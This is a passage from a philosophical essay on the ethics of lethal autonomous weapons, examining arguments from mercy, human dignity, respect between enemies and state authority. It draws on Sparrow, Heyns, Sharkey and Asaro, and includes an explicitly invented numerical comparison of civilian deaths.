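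Zając gives a similar example from the American Civil War. Ulysses Grant, the Union commander, decided not to shell a Confederate army as it fled across a bridge during the evacuation of Richmond. He pitied the men and expected to capture them soon. Over the next week his troops had to fight them again in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Grant at least knew the overall situation and had the legal authority to put his men at extra risk. An ordinary soldier usually has neither that knowledge nor that authority. Zając therefore expects that acts of mercy by ordinary soldiers on the just side do more harm than good on average. He says soldiers on the unjust side shouldn't be fighting at all.

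Zając concludes that combatants have no right to mercy beyond what the law of war already gives them. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute Leveringhaus, who never said they had one. Soldiers can have good reason to show mercy even when nobody has a right to demand it. Zając's argument about the harm mercy can do is a better reply, but it relies on an average that he has not measured. An average would also not settle whether soldiers should be able to show mercy, because they might be good at recognising the cases where it does little harm. Zając allows that mercy made sense in the First World War, which he treats as unjust on both sides. Soldiers who spared unwilling conscripts could start local truces that saved lives in both trenches.

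The harms that Heller and Zając describe fall largely on the merciful soldier's comrades. If machines did the fighting, there would be fewer comrades to endanger, and an army could take greater risks to capture its enemies alive. Zając makes this point about child soldiers. Armies would then be removing the people who might feel mercy just as mercy became less dangerous to their own soldiers.

Commanders could write some of that mercy into a weapon's instructions. Zając suggests that a robot could recognise many child soldiers by their height. But an instruction can cover only what its author foresaw. Zając discusses an American patrol in Afghanistan that found a child of about six whom the Taliban were using as a lookout. The soldiers could have killed the child to protect themselves and their mission, but they refused to treat that as an option. Zając would have soldiers accompany the weapons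 and be able to switch them out of autonomous mode in situations like this.

Even a critic of the mercy argument wants a person nearby in the hardest cases. A veto is enough for that if the person holding it can see the target and has time to use it. But it wouldn't satisfy the right-reasons argument, because someone who merely lets a machine's attack go ahead may have no reason of their own for the killing.

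## The dignity of the person killed

While the right-reasons argument concerns the fault of the killer, many critics of autonomous weapons focus on the victim. They hold that a machine's decision to kill someone is an affront to his dignity, on top of the loss of his life, even if the machine identified him correctly.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) surveyed these claims in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* and found that people mean very different things by them. People use the word "dignity" in at least three arguments. One is that whoever decides to kill a person must be able to grasp what that person's life is worth. Another is that a programmed killing treats a person as an object. A third, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that even enemies owe each other a kind of respect. Critics often treat these as a single argument, although an objection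 that defeats one can fail against another.

### Why lawful targets can complain

All three arguments apply to soldiers as well as civilians. The law of war lets an army kill enemy soldiers while they sleep or retreat, but forbids it to attack soldiers who have surrendered, use weapons designed to cause unnecessary suffering, or degrade its prisoners. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though, as Sparrow observes, it causes no suffering. People whom an army may kill therefore already have some claims to respect, and the dignity arguments add a claim about who, or what, decides to kill them.

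This addition matters because objections about accuracy fail first where nearly everyone is a lawful target. Sparrow, like Heller, thinks machines might do better than soldiers in restricted settings such as fighting at sea or in the air, although he expects them to struggle to recognise a crew too badly hurt to fight. Statistics about civilian deaths do little to support requiring a person to decide whether to sink an enemy submarine, so the argument may have to appeal to something owed to the crew. Where civilians are present, requiring a human decision for the sake of combatants could lead to more civilian deaths if machines are better than humans at sparing civilians.

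In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher criticized the dignity arguments, and Sharkey discusses his criticism at length. Birnbacher thinks civilians are more likely than soldiers to suffer an affront to their dignity, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. But conscripts are forced to serve, and volunteers who accept the risk of being shot don't accept everything else the enemy might do to them, as the ban on torturing prisoners shows.

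### Whether the killer must understand

Heyns describes autonomous weapons as the second step in removing people from killing. Drones made the operator physically absent from the place where force is used, and autonomous weapons make him psychologically absent too, because no person decides, at that moment, to fire. The target then becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" (Heyns, quoted by Sharkey) and faces no enemy whose humanity he could appeal to. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch similarly objects that an inanimate machine could not comprehend the significance of losing a life.

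Set out in full, the argument needs four steps.

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person unless whoever decides on the killing can grasp what that person's life is worth.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a person and attacks him, the machine decides.
3. A machine cannot grasp what a life is worth.
4. So the attack wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target.

Human cruelty is a problem for the first step. A guard who torments a prisoner by threatening his children understands very well what they are worth to him, and uses that understanding to hurt him more. The capacity to grasp a life's value therefore doesn't guarantee respect for it. Defenders can answer that they need only claim the capacity is necessary for respect, and that the cruel guard wrongs his prisoner in a different way.

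But it isn't obvious why such understanding should be necessary. A rockfall that kills a climber understands nothing, and it doesn't insult him. If a machine is equally mindless, it can't insult anyone either, so the insult has to come from the people who sent it. The first step is therefore best read as a claim that people who set out to kill someone owe him a decision by somebody who understands what they are doing. That is a serious moral claim, but it needs its own argument, because the machine's lack of understanding doesn't establish it.

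Heyns's point about appealing to the enemy's humanity is one candidate. It depends on the chance of mercy, so, like Leveringhaus's objection, it is much stronger at a checkpoint than in an attack on a distant submarine.

Heyns also appeals to human rights law, which forbids the "arbitrary" taking of life. According to Sharkey, he holds that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary. But Heyns also explains arbitrary killing in war as killing that violates the law of war, and in the better-than-human case the weapon breaks that law less often than soldiers do. So he must mean something more by "arbitrary", presumably that nobody has considered whether this person should die, which is close to the claim he set out to prove. In his later work he looks for support in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, under which the right to life is a right to a dignified life, whereas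 earlier he relied more on Kant.

### Treating a person as a thing

Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end, never merely as a means. Johnson and Axinn applied this to autonomous weapons in 2013. They argued that to let a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human is to treat a rational being as an object, and so "to abandon the concept of human dignity". The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen likewise objects that these weapons treat people as "disposable inanimate objects".

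The argument is that it is wrong to treat a person as a mere thing, and that a program which attacks whatever fits a stored pattern does this. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, argues similarly that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let something that is itself a mere means decide how to treat them.

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means doesn't fit killing in war very well. A soldier who shoots an enemy machine-gunner isn't using him as a means, since the soldier would be just as happy if the gunner weren't there. The argument therefore has to depend on the idea that the weapon treats a person as a thing. This is plausible because its software handles a man exactly as it would handle a truck, as a set of readings for heat, shape and movement.

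If handling people as data were degrading in itself, the weapon would also degrade every civilian it correctly recognised and left alone, which hardly anyone would say. The wrong must lie in killing someone on the basis of such data. But soldiers also kill on the basis of very little information. The law lets a soldier shoot a man because of his uniform, and the soldier usually knows nothing else about him. A defender of the object argument will say that the soldier can still see that there is a man in the uniform, even as he fires. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the claim that the killer must be able to understand, so here the object argument depends on Heyns's.

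The object argument adds a complaint about evidence, which also applies when humans decide. In Bo's example, a man comes under suspicion because he often changes his phone number. An officer who approves the strike after a glance hardly makes him less of a data point. If the complaint is sound, it supports a duty to find out more about the people on the list, which is a stricter requirement than having someone approve the list.

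Johnson and Axinn also argue that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow the values of its programmers. This claim fits poorly with the rest of their case, because if the programmers' values govern the killing, then people have decided what sort of person to kill and why. We can then ask whether they decided respectfully.

### Respect between enemies

Nagel wrote "War and Massacre" in 1972, during the Vietnam War, to explain why some acts are wrong in war even when they would save lives. He thought hostility was a relation between persons and had to be directed at its proper object. Someone arguing with a taxi driver over an excessive fare may dispute the fare but should not mock his accent or let down his tyres. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy because that enemy is fighting, but may not kill the enemy's family to break his will. Nagel similarly objected to flamethrowers and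 napalm because they do far more to the human being than is needed to stop the combatant.

Sparrow starts from a passage in which Nagel says that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject" and should show an attitude "to him rather than just to the situation". Sparrow applies this idea to the rule of distinction. He argues that an attacker who asks whether the person in front of him is a combatant admits that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges that person's humanity. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and derives the rules for fighting wars from Kant's duty to treat every rational being as an end.

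The argument against autonomous weapons then runs as follows.

1. Even in war, a killing is permissible only if the killer relates to the target as one person to another, and attacks him because of what makes him a combatant.
2. Only a person can stand in that relation to him.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person decides whether that target should live or die.
4. So the killing is impermissible, however accurate the weapon.

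The argument from Nagel's principle deals with human cruelty better than the other two. The sadist relates to his victim as a person, but with contempt, and the principle rules out his killing as well as the machine's. The argument also explains how killing could be compatible with respect, which the other two leave largely unexplained.

The argument is weakest at its third step, which assumes that the robot does the killing, as Sparrow recognises. If the killer is instead the officer who releases the robot, the relation that matters is between the officer and the target.

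### Weapons that recognise nobody

In a 2016 reply in the same journal, Jenkins and Purves argued that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Artillery shells and missiles cannot recognise anyone either. If the people who fire them can still respect those they kill, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow had anticipated much of this. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there. When someone lays a mine, it is not yet settled who the victim will be. So if attacking an unknown or undetermined victim rules out respect for that person, it also rules out respect for the victims of these older weapons.

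One response is to accept that the dignity objection also applies to weapons already in use. Sparrow notes that people already feel uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, and that comparing these with autonomous weapons might make them more uneasy. This response is consistent, but it turns an objection to one new kind of weapon into an objection to much of modern warfare, which won't persuade a state that intends to keep its missiles.

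Sparrow also argues that the more the weapons' supporters praise a machine for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits its commander's intentions. A machine could fall well short of being a moral agent and still have enough agency, or something resembling it, to come between the commander and the victim. But he grants that some of the weapons now planned would have no agency at all. For those he relies on convention, arguing that most people understand being killed by a robot as being treated "like vermin". He concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like.

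Sparrow's own definition of an autonomous weapon provides a better contrast. Even when such a weapon works perfectly, he writes, some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why. An artillery officer who shells a trench knows that the people in it are targets because they are enemy soldiers holding a position. Someone who launches a weapon that has learned its own criteria may know that it is usually right without knowing what about a man triggers the attack, which could be his rifle, his walk or the people standing next to him. If respect means attacking someone because of what makes him a combatant, the person who launches this weapon can't be sure of having done so.

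Nagel's principle would then be an objection to some autonomous weapons, but not to all of them or to artillery. It would allow a weapon that attacks only one type of tank, by criteria its commander understands, but not an ordinary mine, which responds only to weight. The objection would weaken if engineers learned to explain what their software responds to.

Jenkins and Purves also think that an ordinary understanding of respect allows sending an autonomous weapon when sending soldiers would be permissible but the weapon would probably kill fewer civilians. Civilians are also persons who deserve respect, and a commander who sent soldiers out of respect for the enemy's fighters would find it hard to justify that choice to the families of the additional civilians killed.

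Sparrow gives a reason to resist this kind of comparison. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Each soldier could obey the rules perfectly, so we can demand that he does, even though soldiers seldom manage it. With a machine, Sparrow says, we would be fielding something we expect to violate the rules. This is a good answer to the soldier but a weaker one to a commander choosing between two forces, because he can predict violations by his own troops as well.

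Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow thinks such consent counts for little because the civilians were choosing between two dangers that others had forced on them. He is right that their preference doesn't justify attacking the area. But if one of the two forces is going to attack anyway, it would be strange to say that sending the one they fear more respects their dignity.

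### From single weapons to whole operations

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* shifts from autonomous weapon systems to what its subtitle calls "autonomous military operations". This larger scale matters to the argument from respect because software could run most of an operation even if none of the weapons is autonomous. For example, one program might propose the objectives, a second list the targets and a third assign the aircraft, while a pilot releases every bomb.

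A pilot who has only coordinates doesn't seem to supply the relation between persons that the 2016 article found missing. Nagel's principle concerns what the attack responds to, and this pilot isn't responding to anything about the person attacked. The Strategy Bridge therefore seems too generous to decision-support tools when it holds, roughly, that humans maintain respect for the people affected as long as they make the decision to kill or act on what the software recommends.

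Armies have always divided up this knowledge. A gunner fires at coordinates because he trusts an intelligence officer who knows who is there, and it would be odd to call every bombardment disrespectful because the gunner doesn't know. Perhaps it is enough that somebody in the chain knows why these people are targets and orders the attack for that reason. An automated operation could fail even this weaker test, although a person fired every weapon, if everyone relied on the software's choice of targets and nobody knew the reasons for it. An autonomous weapon could pass the test if the staff who planned the attack had identified the enemy unit and sent the weapon against that unit alone. Anyone who wants human control in order to preserve respect between enemies should therefore worry at least as much about the people who draw up the target list as about the person who fires.

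### What dignity is supposed to mean

Dignity has a reputation for being vague, and the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion". Sharkey describes a well-known puzzle about concentration camps. We say that the guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that every human being has a dignity nobody can take away. The usual solution is to distinguish two senses of the word: standing or self-respect, which people can lose, and the worth that grounds their human rights, which they can't. Arguments about autonomous weapons need the second sense, because people who use such weapons might fail to respect a victim's worth even though they can't remove it.

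Birnbacher complains that writers in this debate use the word "dignity" too loosely. Some use it for morality as a whole, so every wrong act violates dignity and the concept explains nothing. Some use it to express revulsion, and others apply it to the human species, as when they say that letting machines make lethal decisions is an affront to humanity. He would apply it only to individuals and tie it to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

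Sharkey's answer to the point about the species is that each time someone delegates a decision to kill, they may violate the dignity of the particular person who dies. Birnbacher's list is harder to answer. He thinks an autonomous weapon could violate civilians' dignity by filling them with dread, because they couldn't predict what it would do and might doubt that it could tell them from fighters. He doesn't think a weapon humiliates people merely by being autonomous. But remotely piloted drones and missiles also cause dread. Dread is an effect of the weapons that would fade if people came to trust them, and it would hardly arise in a naval battle far from any coast. On Birnbacher's account, then, dignity gives mostly an instrumental reason for human control, and an uncertain one.

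In a 2018 post on a Red Cross blog, Pop complained that critics assert a link between machine killing and dignity without explaining it. If dignity means the unconditional worth of a being who can choose for himself, then any force that destroys his power to choose violates his dignity, whether a human or a machine decides to use it. Pop also considered the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that dignity originated in noble rank, which modern societies have extended to everybody. On this view, one could object to being killed by something of lower standing. Pop pointed out that critics of autonomous weapons don't argue this, but the argument would at least explain why the decision-maker matters apart from the manner of death. In parts of Europe, condemned noblemen could once expect to be beheaded while commoners were hanged, and the difference mattered to them although both died.

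Saxton (2016) objects that war constantly compromises dignity, because commanders sacrifice people for military objectives. He doesn't think a weapon violates dignity solely because it is autonomous. He worries about the growing moral distance between soldiers and their targets, but would rather keep enough human control over autonomous weapons than ban them.

A soldier might add that he cares much more about how he dies than about who decides. Sparrow acknowledges that the ethics of war permits weapons that leave people "mangled and bleeding to death in the mud". A Hellfire missile does the same damage whether it comes from a crewed helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous aircraft. The philosopher Patrick Lin has suggested that autonomous weapons could wound instead of killing, since they have no lives to protect. If so, a soldier might well prefer to be attacked by one.

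Sparrow replies that launching an autonomous aircraft is not the same as simply launching a Hellfire missile, because the aircraft is the means by which the officer kills, and a means can be disrespectful even if the explosion is identical. This shows that an equally painful death needn't settle the matter, but not that this particular means is disrespectful. For that, Sparrow still needs either the claim that the robot itself does the killing or the convention he falls back on. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer Saxton more simply that even if armies violate dignity all the time, that doesn't excuse adding another way of doing it. But they can't also say that all killing in war violates dignity, because then a human decision wouldn't make the killing any better.

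### How far a ban should rest on dignity

Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they are against human dignity, but she denies that they are unique in this. She considers a broad account by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that a life worthy of dignity requires a minimum level of ten capabilities, including living to a normal age and developing emotionally without being blighted by fear. On this account, autonomous weapons would threaten at least four of the ten, but so would many other weapons. For example, any weapon that kills a young man prevents him from reaching a normal age.

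Sharkey sees why campaigners say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, since the charge provokes a strong reaction even in people who couldn't define the word. But she also sees that its vagueness is a problem. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST, its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey points out that nobody can tell what else the promise ruled out. It might have been all military research, or only research on weapons that break the law of war.

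She advises using dignity as one argument among several, and doesn't think it is the most compelling. She puts more trust in the technical argument about distinction and proportionality, and in 2019 she saw no good reason to expect that anyone could program or train machines to understand what is morally acceptable. Her advice was sensible for a campaign against the weapons of that time. But the technical argument is the first to fail in the better-than-human case, and software has improved a great deal since she wrote. An argument from dignity is supposed to hold despite such improvement. Of the three dignity arguments, Nagel's has the best chance of doing so, provided its defenders can explain whose knowledge of the target counts as respect and why a commander who launches a well-understood weapon lacks that knowledge.

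## Whether dignity forbids machine killing absolutely or can be outweighed

Suppose that killing combatants with an autonomous weapon wrongs them because no person decided on their deaths. If the weapon is better than human soldiers at avoiding civilian deaths, an army that refuses to use it spares combatants this wrong but kills more civilians. Whether the army should still refuse depends on how strong the dignity objection is.

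An absolutist holds that nobody may let a machine decide to kill a person, however many lives this would save. On a threshold view, the prohibition applies unless obeying it would lead to enough additional deaths. Someone who treats the dignity objection as a pro tanto reason weighs it against lives in every case, even when only a few are at stake.

All three positions make the objection non-contingent, meaning that better engineering can't remove it. A non-contingent objection can still be outweighed. If you miss a meeting with a friend because you stopped to help at a car crash, you still owe your friend an apology, because your promise to be there counted even though helping mattered more. Similarly, an army that chose an autonomous weapon because its greater accuracy would spare civilians might still wrong the fighters it killed. If so, it would have a reason to return to human decisions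 whenever doing so would not lead to more deaths.

### Where the authors stand

Heyns reaches an absolutist conclusion, since he would prohibit full autonomy even if risk analysts could show that very large numbers of lives were at stake. Some of his reasoning is less absolute. He writes that choosing between humans and machines requires judging all the advantages and disadvantages, including what a dignified life involves. He also compares autonomous weapons to mass surveillance. He thinks the value of privacy rules out surveillance beyond a certain point, even if more of it would make people safer. That leaves room for weighing privacy against safety below that point.

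He also argues that the number of lives saved should not decide the matter. He reads the right to life as a right to a dignified life, so he denies that a weapon that saves more lives automatically serves that right better. But civilians who die because an army refused to use a more accurate weapon lose dignified lives too.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser clearly take the pro tanto view. They call their reason against autonomous weapons strong, but accept that it could be outweighed if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. Amoroso and several co-authors come close to the absolute view. In a 2018 passage that Heller quotes, they say that dignity provides a reason for a ban that "cannot be overridden by any envisaged technological developments".

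Heller groups Leveringhaus with them because he wrote that one could imagine a technically perfect killer robot and still oppose it. That makes his objection non-contingent, but it doesn't commit him to opposing the robot at any cost in lives. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge campaigners to put dignity first, because an objection based on distinction lapses once machines can tell civilians from combatants. This is a good reason to want a non-contingent objection, but such an objection may not be enough to justify a ban. A machine that distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers do would also save civilians, and the lives saved might outweigh the dignity objection.

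Sparrow is harder to place. Heller calls him a "soft" deontologist, meaning someone who thinks acts can be wrong regardless of their results but that good enough results can outweigh this. Heller presumes that Sparrow would change his mind if the weapons complied with the law better than soldiers. He cites Sparrow's statement that killing fewer noncombatants would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for the weapons, whatever the other ethical concerns. But Sparrow writes this while setting out Arkin's best reply to his critics, and a strong consequentialist case doesn't settle whether using the weapons is right. Shortly afterwards, Sparrow argues that Arkin may be using the wrong standard, and he ends by supporting a treaty that would ban the weapons as evil in themselves.

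Sparrow doesn't say, however, that the ban should stand whatever the consequences. He writes that the case for the weapons depends partly on the relative weight of consequences and duties, and he doesn't assign those weights. His fallback argument also fits badly with an absolute ban. If being killed by a robot is disrespectful because most people understand it that way, the public could come to see it differently, perhaps after watching robots spare children whom soldiers would have killed, and there would then be no objection to outweigh.

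Nagel, whose account of respect Sparrow uses, comes closest to a threshold view. He defended absolute restrictions in war, but thought it might become impossible to keep to them when the harm from doing so was overwhelming and extremely certain. Even then, he didn't conclude that breaking them would be right, because a person in that position might have no innocent course of action left.

Absolutists also have a harder time defining what they object to. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity. An absolute prohibition requires the conflict to occur every time, while someone who weighs the dignity objection against other considerations can say that some autonomous weapons offend dignity more than others.

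### Counting the cost in civilian lives

Suppose that for every 1,000 combatants killed, soldiers also kill 100 civilians and autonomous weapons kill 20. An absolutist must accept the 80 additional civilian deaths. He may add that the army should fight less, which is good advice whichever weapon it uses, but soldiers would still kill civilians at the higher rate in the attacks that go ahead.

If dignity can be outweighed, let *d* be the wrong done to each combatant who dies without a human decision, measured in civilian deaths. The combatants die either way, so their deaths cancel out. Using soldiers is then as bad as 100 civilian deaths, and using machines is as bad as 20 + 1,000*d*. Machines are preferable if 20 + 1,000*d* is less than 100, so *d* must be below 0.08. At exactly 0.08, wronging 12.5 combatants in this way is as bad as killing one civilian.

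Heyns thinks that a machine also violates the dignity of the people it kills incidentally. Counting the 20 civilians among those it wrongs lowers the limit only slightly, to about 0.078. The limit changes more if soldiers also kill disrespectfully. If half of the combatants they killed suffered an equal wrong, because the soldiers acted from contempt or without thinking, the limit would double to 0.16.

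The threshold view can give different answers for a war and for the raids that make it up. Suppose the prohibition gives way when obeying it would lead to 500 more civilian deaths. In a raid that kills 10 combatants, using machines would save less than one civilian on average, so the prohibition holds. Over a war of 1,000 such raids, machines would save 800 civilians, so it gives way. The army would have to refuse the machines in every raid, yet could use them for the whole war. A defender could express the threshold as a rate, such as 80 civilians per 1,000 combatants, but in this example that gives the same answers as weighing with *d* set at 0.08.

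Armies also usually have an option between relying on a machine alone and using soldiers without one. They can let the software find targets and have an officer decide on each attack. Suppose this arrangement kills 25 civilians per 1,000 combatants, because the officer sometimes wrongly overrules the software.

| Invented comparison, per 1,000 combatants killed | Civilians killed with human decisions | Civilians killed by machines alone | Machines preferable if *d* is below |
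|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers without software, in a city | 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Officer deciding on the software's targets, in a city | 25 | 20 | 0.005 |
| Crewed ships, far from any coast | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |

A pro tanto objection is therefore much stronger against removing the last human decision from an accurate system than against replacing unaided soldiers. To justify keeping the officer, each combatant's claim to a human decision needs to be worth only one two-hundredth of a civilian's life. But this assumes that the officer's decision gives combatants what dignity requires, and it may not if he knows nothing about the people he is killing. In that case, the army would be sacrificing five civilians without protecting the combatants' dignity.

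At sea, even a tiny *d* could justify human decisions, because there are so few civilians to save. Objections about accuracy are weakest there, as the previous sections explained, so a pro tanto dignity objection could matter most at sea. But the navy's own losses would also count. If machines saved 50 of its sailors for every 1,000 enemies killed, and those lives counted the same as civilians' lives, the limit that *d* must exceed at sea would rise from 0.001 to 0.051.

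### What could justify a value for *d*

None of these authors gives *d* a value. One way to estimate it is to ask the people who might be killed. If *d* were 0.08, and a fighter counted his own death as equal to a civilian's, he should accept a rise in his risk of dying from 10 per cent to 10.8 per cent to have a person make the decision. Some fighters might accept this, but others might prefer the machine. Heller cites Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that a human killer adds to the victim's anguish because he could show pity and won't. He also cites Jens David Ohlin's point that a machine would kill without racial or religious hatred. For anyone who prefers the machine on these grounds, *d* is negative.

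A defender of dignity can reply that captors can degrade a prisoner even if he doesn't mind how they treat him. That may be right, but then something other than preferences must determine *d*.

Military practice suggests that *d* is low, at least for some weapons. Heller gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which can seek out any submarine within its range after a helicopter drops it. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine listened for submarines and automatically fired a torpedo at any that sounded Soviet. Nobody chose which crew would die, yet Heller says that such weapons have met no ethical objection. Perhaps people haven't thought about them, or perhaps *d* is lower when the commander understands what the weapon responds to, as Nagel's principle suggests. If the second explanation is right, weapons that search towns would tend to have the highest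 *d*, and towns are also where an accurate machine could save the most civilians.

MacIntosh proposes a more direct test, a choice between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only someone deserving. Heller agrees with him that most people would choose the robot. But the test compares one killing by a machine with one wrongful death, so choosing the robot shows only that *d* is less than 1. Someone who chose it could still set *d* at 0.5, high enough to favour soldiers in all three comparisons in the table.

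An absolutist will object to introducing *d* at all. Kant held that people have a dignity above all price and, unlike things with a price, cannot be exchanged for something equivalent. But civilians have dignity too, and the army still has to choose a weapon. If it sends soldiers without software into the city, it acts as though *d* were at least 0.08, even if nobody in the army would put a number on it.

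A value that high is hard to defend for people whom the army may lawfully kill and will kill anyway. It would mean sacrificing a civilian so that about 13 fighters are killed by a human decision rather than a machine's. A value above 0.005 is easier to believe. The comparison with an officer in charge is therefore much closer than the comparison with unaided soldiers, and the result depends on what the officer does.

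### What civilians would choose in advance

The strongest argument for letting lives outweigh dignity appeals to the interests of the people in danger. Suppose 1,000 fighters will die in a battle for a town of 10,000 civilians, and each civilian has a 1 per cent chance of dying if soldiers attack and 0.2 per cent if machines do. Before anyone knows who will die, every civilian has good reason to choose the machines. Many of the town's defenders might choose them too, because their children live there.

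If the attackers refuse to use machines on grounds of dignity, it is hard to say whose dignity they are protecting. Zając reads dignity arguments as claims that combatants have moral rights beyond those in the law of war. On that reading, the refusal benefits fighters who will die anyway, and 80 civilians die as a result.

Sparrow's complaint that such civilians are choosing under threat doesn't answer this. A better reply is that civilians can't waive a fighter's claim to a human decision, because that right belongs to the fighter. Suppose officials asked a city's residents in advance whether the police should torture terrorists who had hidden bombs there. Residents who never expected to be suspects would have a reason to say yes, but their agreement wouldn't take away a prisoner's right not to be tortured.

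This reply stops the advance choice from refuting absolutism, but it assumes that the fighter has such a claim, and one as strong as the prisoner's. It also gives up the claim that the refusal protects the civilians. Heyns resists describing the conflict as one between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity. He points out that using autonomous weapons could also wrong the people in whose name an army uses them, and the victims of the weapons' errors if nobody is accountable. These wrongs would count further against using the machines, but a critic of absolutism can weigh them too.

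### Torture and the hijacked aircraft

Heyns observes that human rights law prohibits torture even when it could save lives. The comparison fits machine killing in one important respect, because the ban on torture protects captured soldiers whom their enemies could lawfully have killed an hour earlier. A person can therefore be a lawful target and still have other rights that no benefit overrides.

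In other respects the comparison fits badly. A captor can obey the ban by leaving the prisoner alone, which spares the prisoner a terrible injury, but a fighter still dies if the army attacks him with soldiers instead of machines. The army doesn't avoid killing by refusing the machines either, because its own soldiers kill the 80 additional civilians. Defenders of absolute prohibitions often say that we are more responsible for harm we do than for harm we fail to prevent others from doing. That can explain why the police must not torture a bomber, but not why an army should choose a method that leads it to kill more civilians itself.

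An absolutist could appeal to intention instead. The soldiers foresee civilian deaths but don't intend them, whereas the army intends to kill the combatants. The absolutist would then have to hold that intentionally killing a lawful target by machine is worse than killing any number of additional civilians as a foreseen side effect. The law of war gives foreseen deaths more weight than that, since its rule of proportionality can forbid an attack because of them.

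The other comparison concerns a German law that authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if attackers intended to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* that the law violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity "insofar as innocent people on board the aircraft would be affected". The court ruled this way even though the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway and shooting down the plane might save many people on the ground. The judges also refused to assume that people who board a plane consent to its being shot down. The legal scholar Lepsius describes the question in the case as whether security concerns may override individual lives, and the court's answer was a clear no. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives another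 ground for the decision, that the federal government had no power to make such a law.

The court did refuse to trade the dignity of innocent passengers for other lives, but it saw no violation of dignity in shooting at the hijackers alone, since they were responsible for the attack. In war, civilians most resemble the passengers, and combatants are closer to the hijackers. The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that a lawful target has an absolute right to a human decision. If it applied to war at all, it would count against any attack that was certain to kill civilians, whether a person or a machine decided on it.

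Heyns draws a different lesson from the case. He thinks the law was wrong partly because legislators decided in advance, about a hypothetical situation, that a certain category of people could be killed. He makes the same objection to mandatory death sentences, which leave a judge no chance to consider the particular case, and to programming fully autonomous weapons. But the law of war also permits armies, in advance, to kill enemy combatants as a category, and Heyns accepts that commanders may target them because of their status.

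He could answer that the law of war permits killing combatants but doesn't require it, whereas a mandatory sentence leaves no choice. A weapon that fires at everyone who matches a description is more like the mandatory sentence. This is a good reason to let someone call off an attack, but not a good reason to forbid machine killing regardless of the consequences.

Rules about weapons are a closer comparison, because they restrict how armies may kill people they are allowed to kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare, even though police may use it on crowds. The rule has no exception for cases where fighters are hiding among civilians in a building and gas might drive everyone out alive. States have therefore accepted a prohibition that could lead to civilian deaths in a particular battle. They usually justify it by the risk that an enemy might mistake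 tear gas for something deadlier and retaliate, rather than by an absolute right. Heyns similarly argues that states should ban landmines because the risk of misuse is so high, even though an army could sometimes use them lawfully. A treaty could also prohibit fully autonomous weapons without exception, even if every reason for the ban could be outweighed, as long as allowing exceptions would do more harm than good.

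## State authority to kill and the need for a human author

The dignity objection is mainly a complaint on behalf of the people a weapon kills. Citizens of the attacking state may also have a complaint, because their army kills in their name. Soldiers may kill strangers to advance a policy, although ordinary people may not. One explanation is that a soldier's killing is an act of the public, because an official decided on it in the public's name. On this view, if software made the decision instead of an official, the state had no authority to cause the death.

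Heyns treats the citizens' complaint as a matter of dignity too. He thinks people's dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for the results, and that fully autonomous weapons could take this away from the people an army fights for. But the complaint doesn't depend on what the victims want. Even if every enemy soldier preferred to face machines, citizens of the attacking state could object that nobody acting for them had decided whom to kill.

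### Delegating the authority to kill

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave an early and influential version of the argument. It has four steps.

1. Soldiers and officials have authority to kill only if they first consider whether the killing is justified.
2. Nobody can delegate more authority than they have.
3. An automated process can neither consider that question nor take responsibility for the answer.
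4. So nobody can give an automated process the authority to kill.

The second step comes from Heyns's restatement of the argument. Asaro relies instead on the chain of command. A general can delegate a decision to a colonel, who can delegate it to a captain. But at each level a responsible person takes on the authority, and the superior still has to supervise. Since a weapon isn't a responsible person, the chain has to end with a human.

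Asaro concludes that no level of performance would justify letting a machine decide to kill. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would use it to advise soldiers. He wants a human decision in "each and every use of force", made by someone with the training, information and time to think about it. He writes that a badly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen may "be no better than an automaton".

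Many soldiers fire with hardly any thought, which seems to count against the first step. Asaro answers that we make allowances for people under extreme stress but shouldn't take their decisions as our standard. This reply is reasonable, but it means that much of the killing in war also fails to meet the standard.

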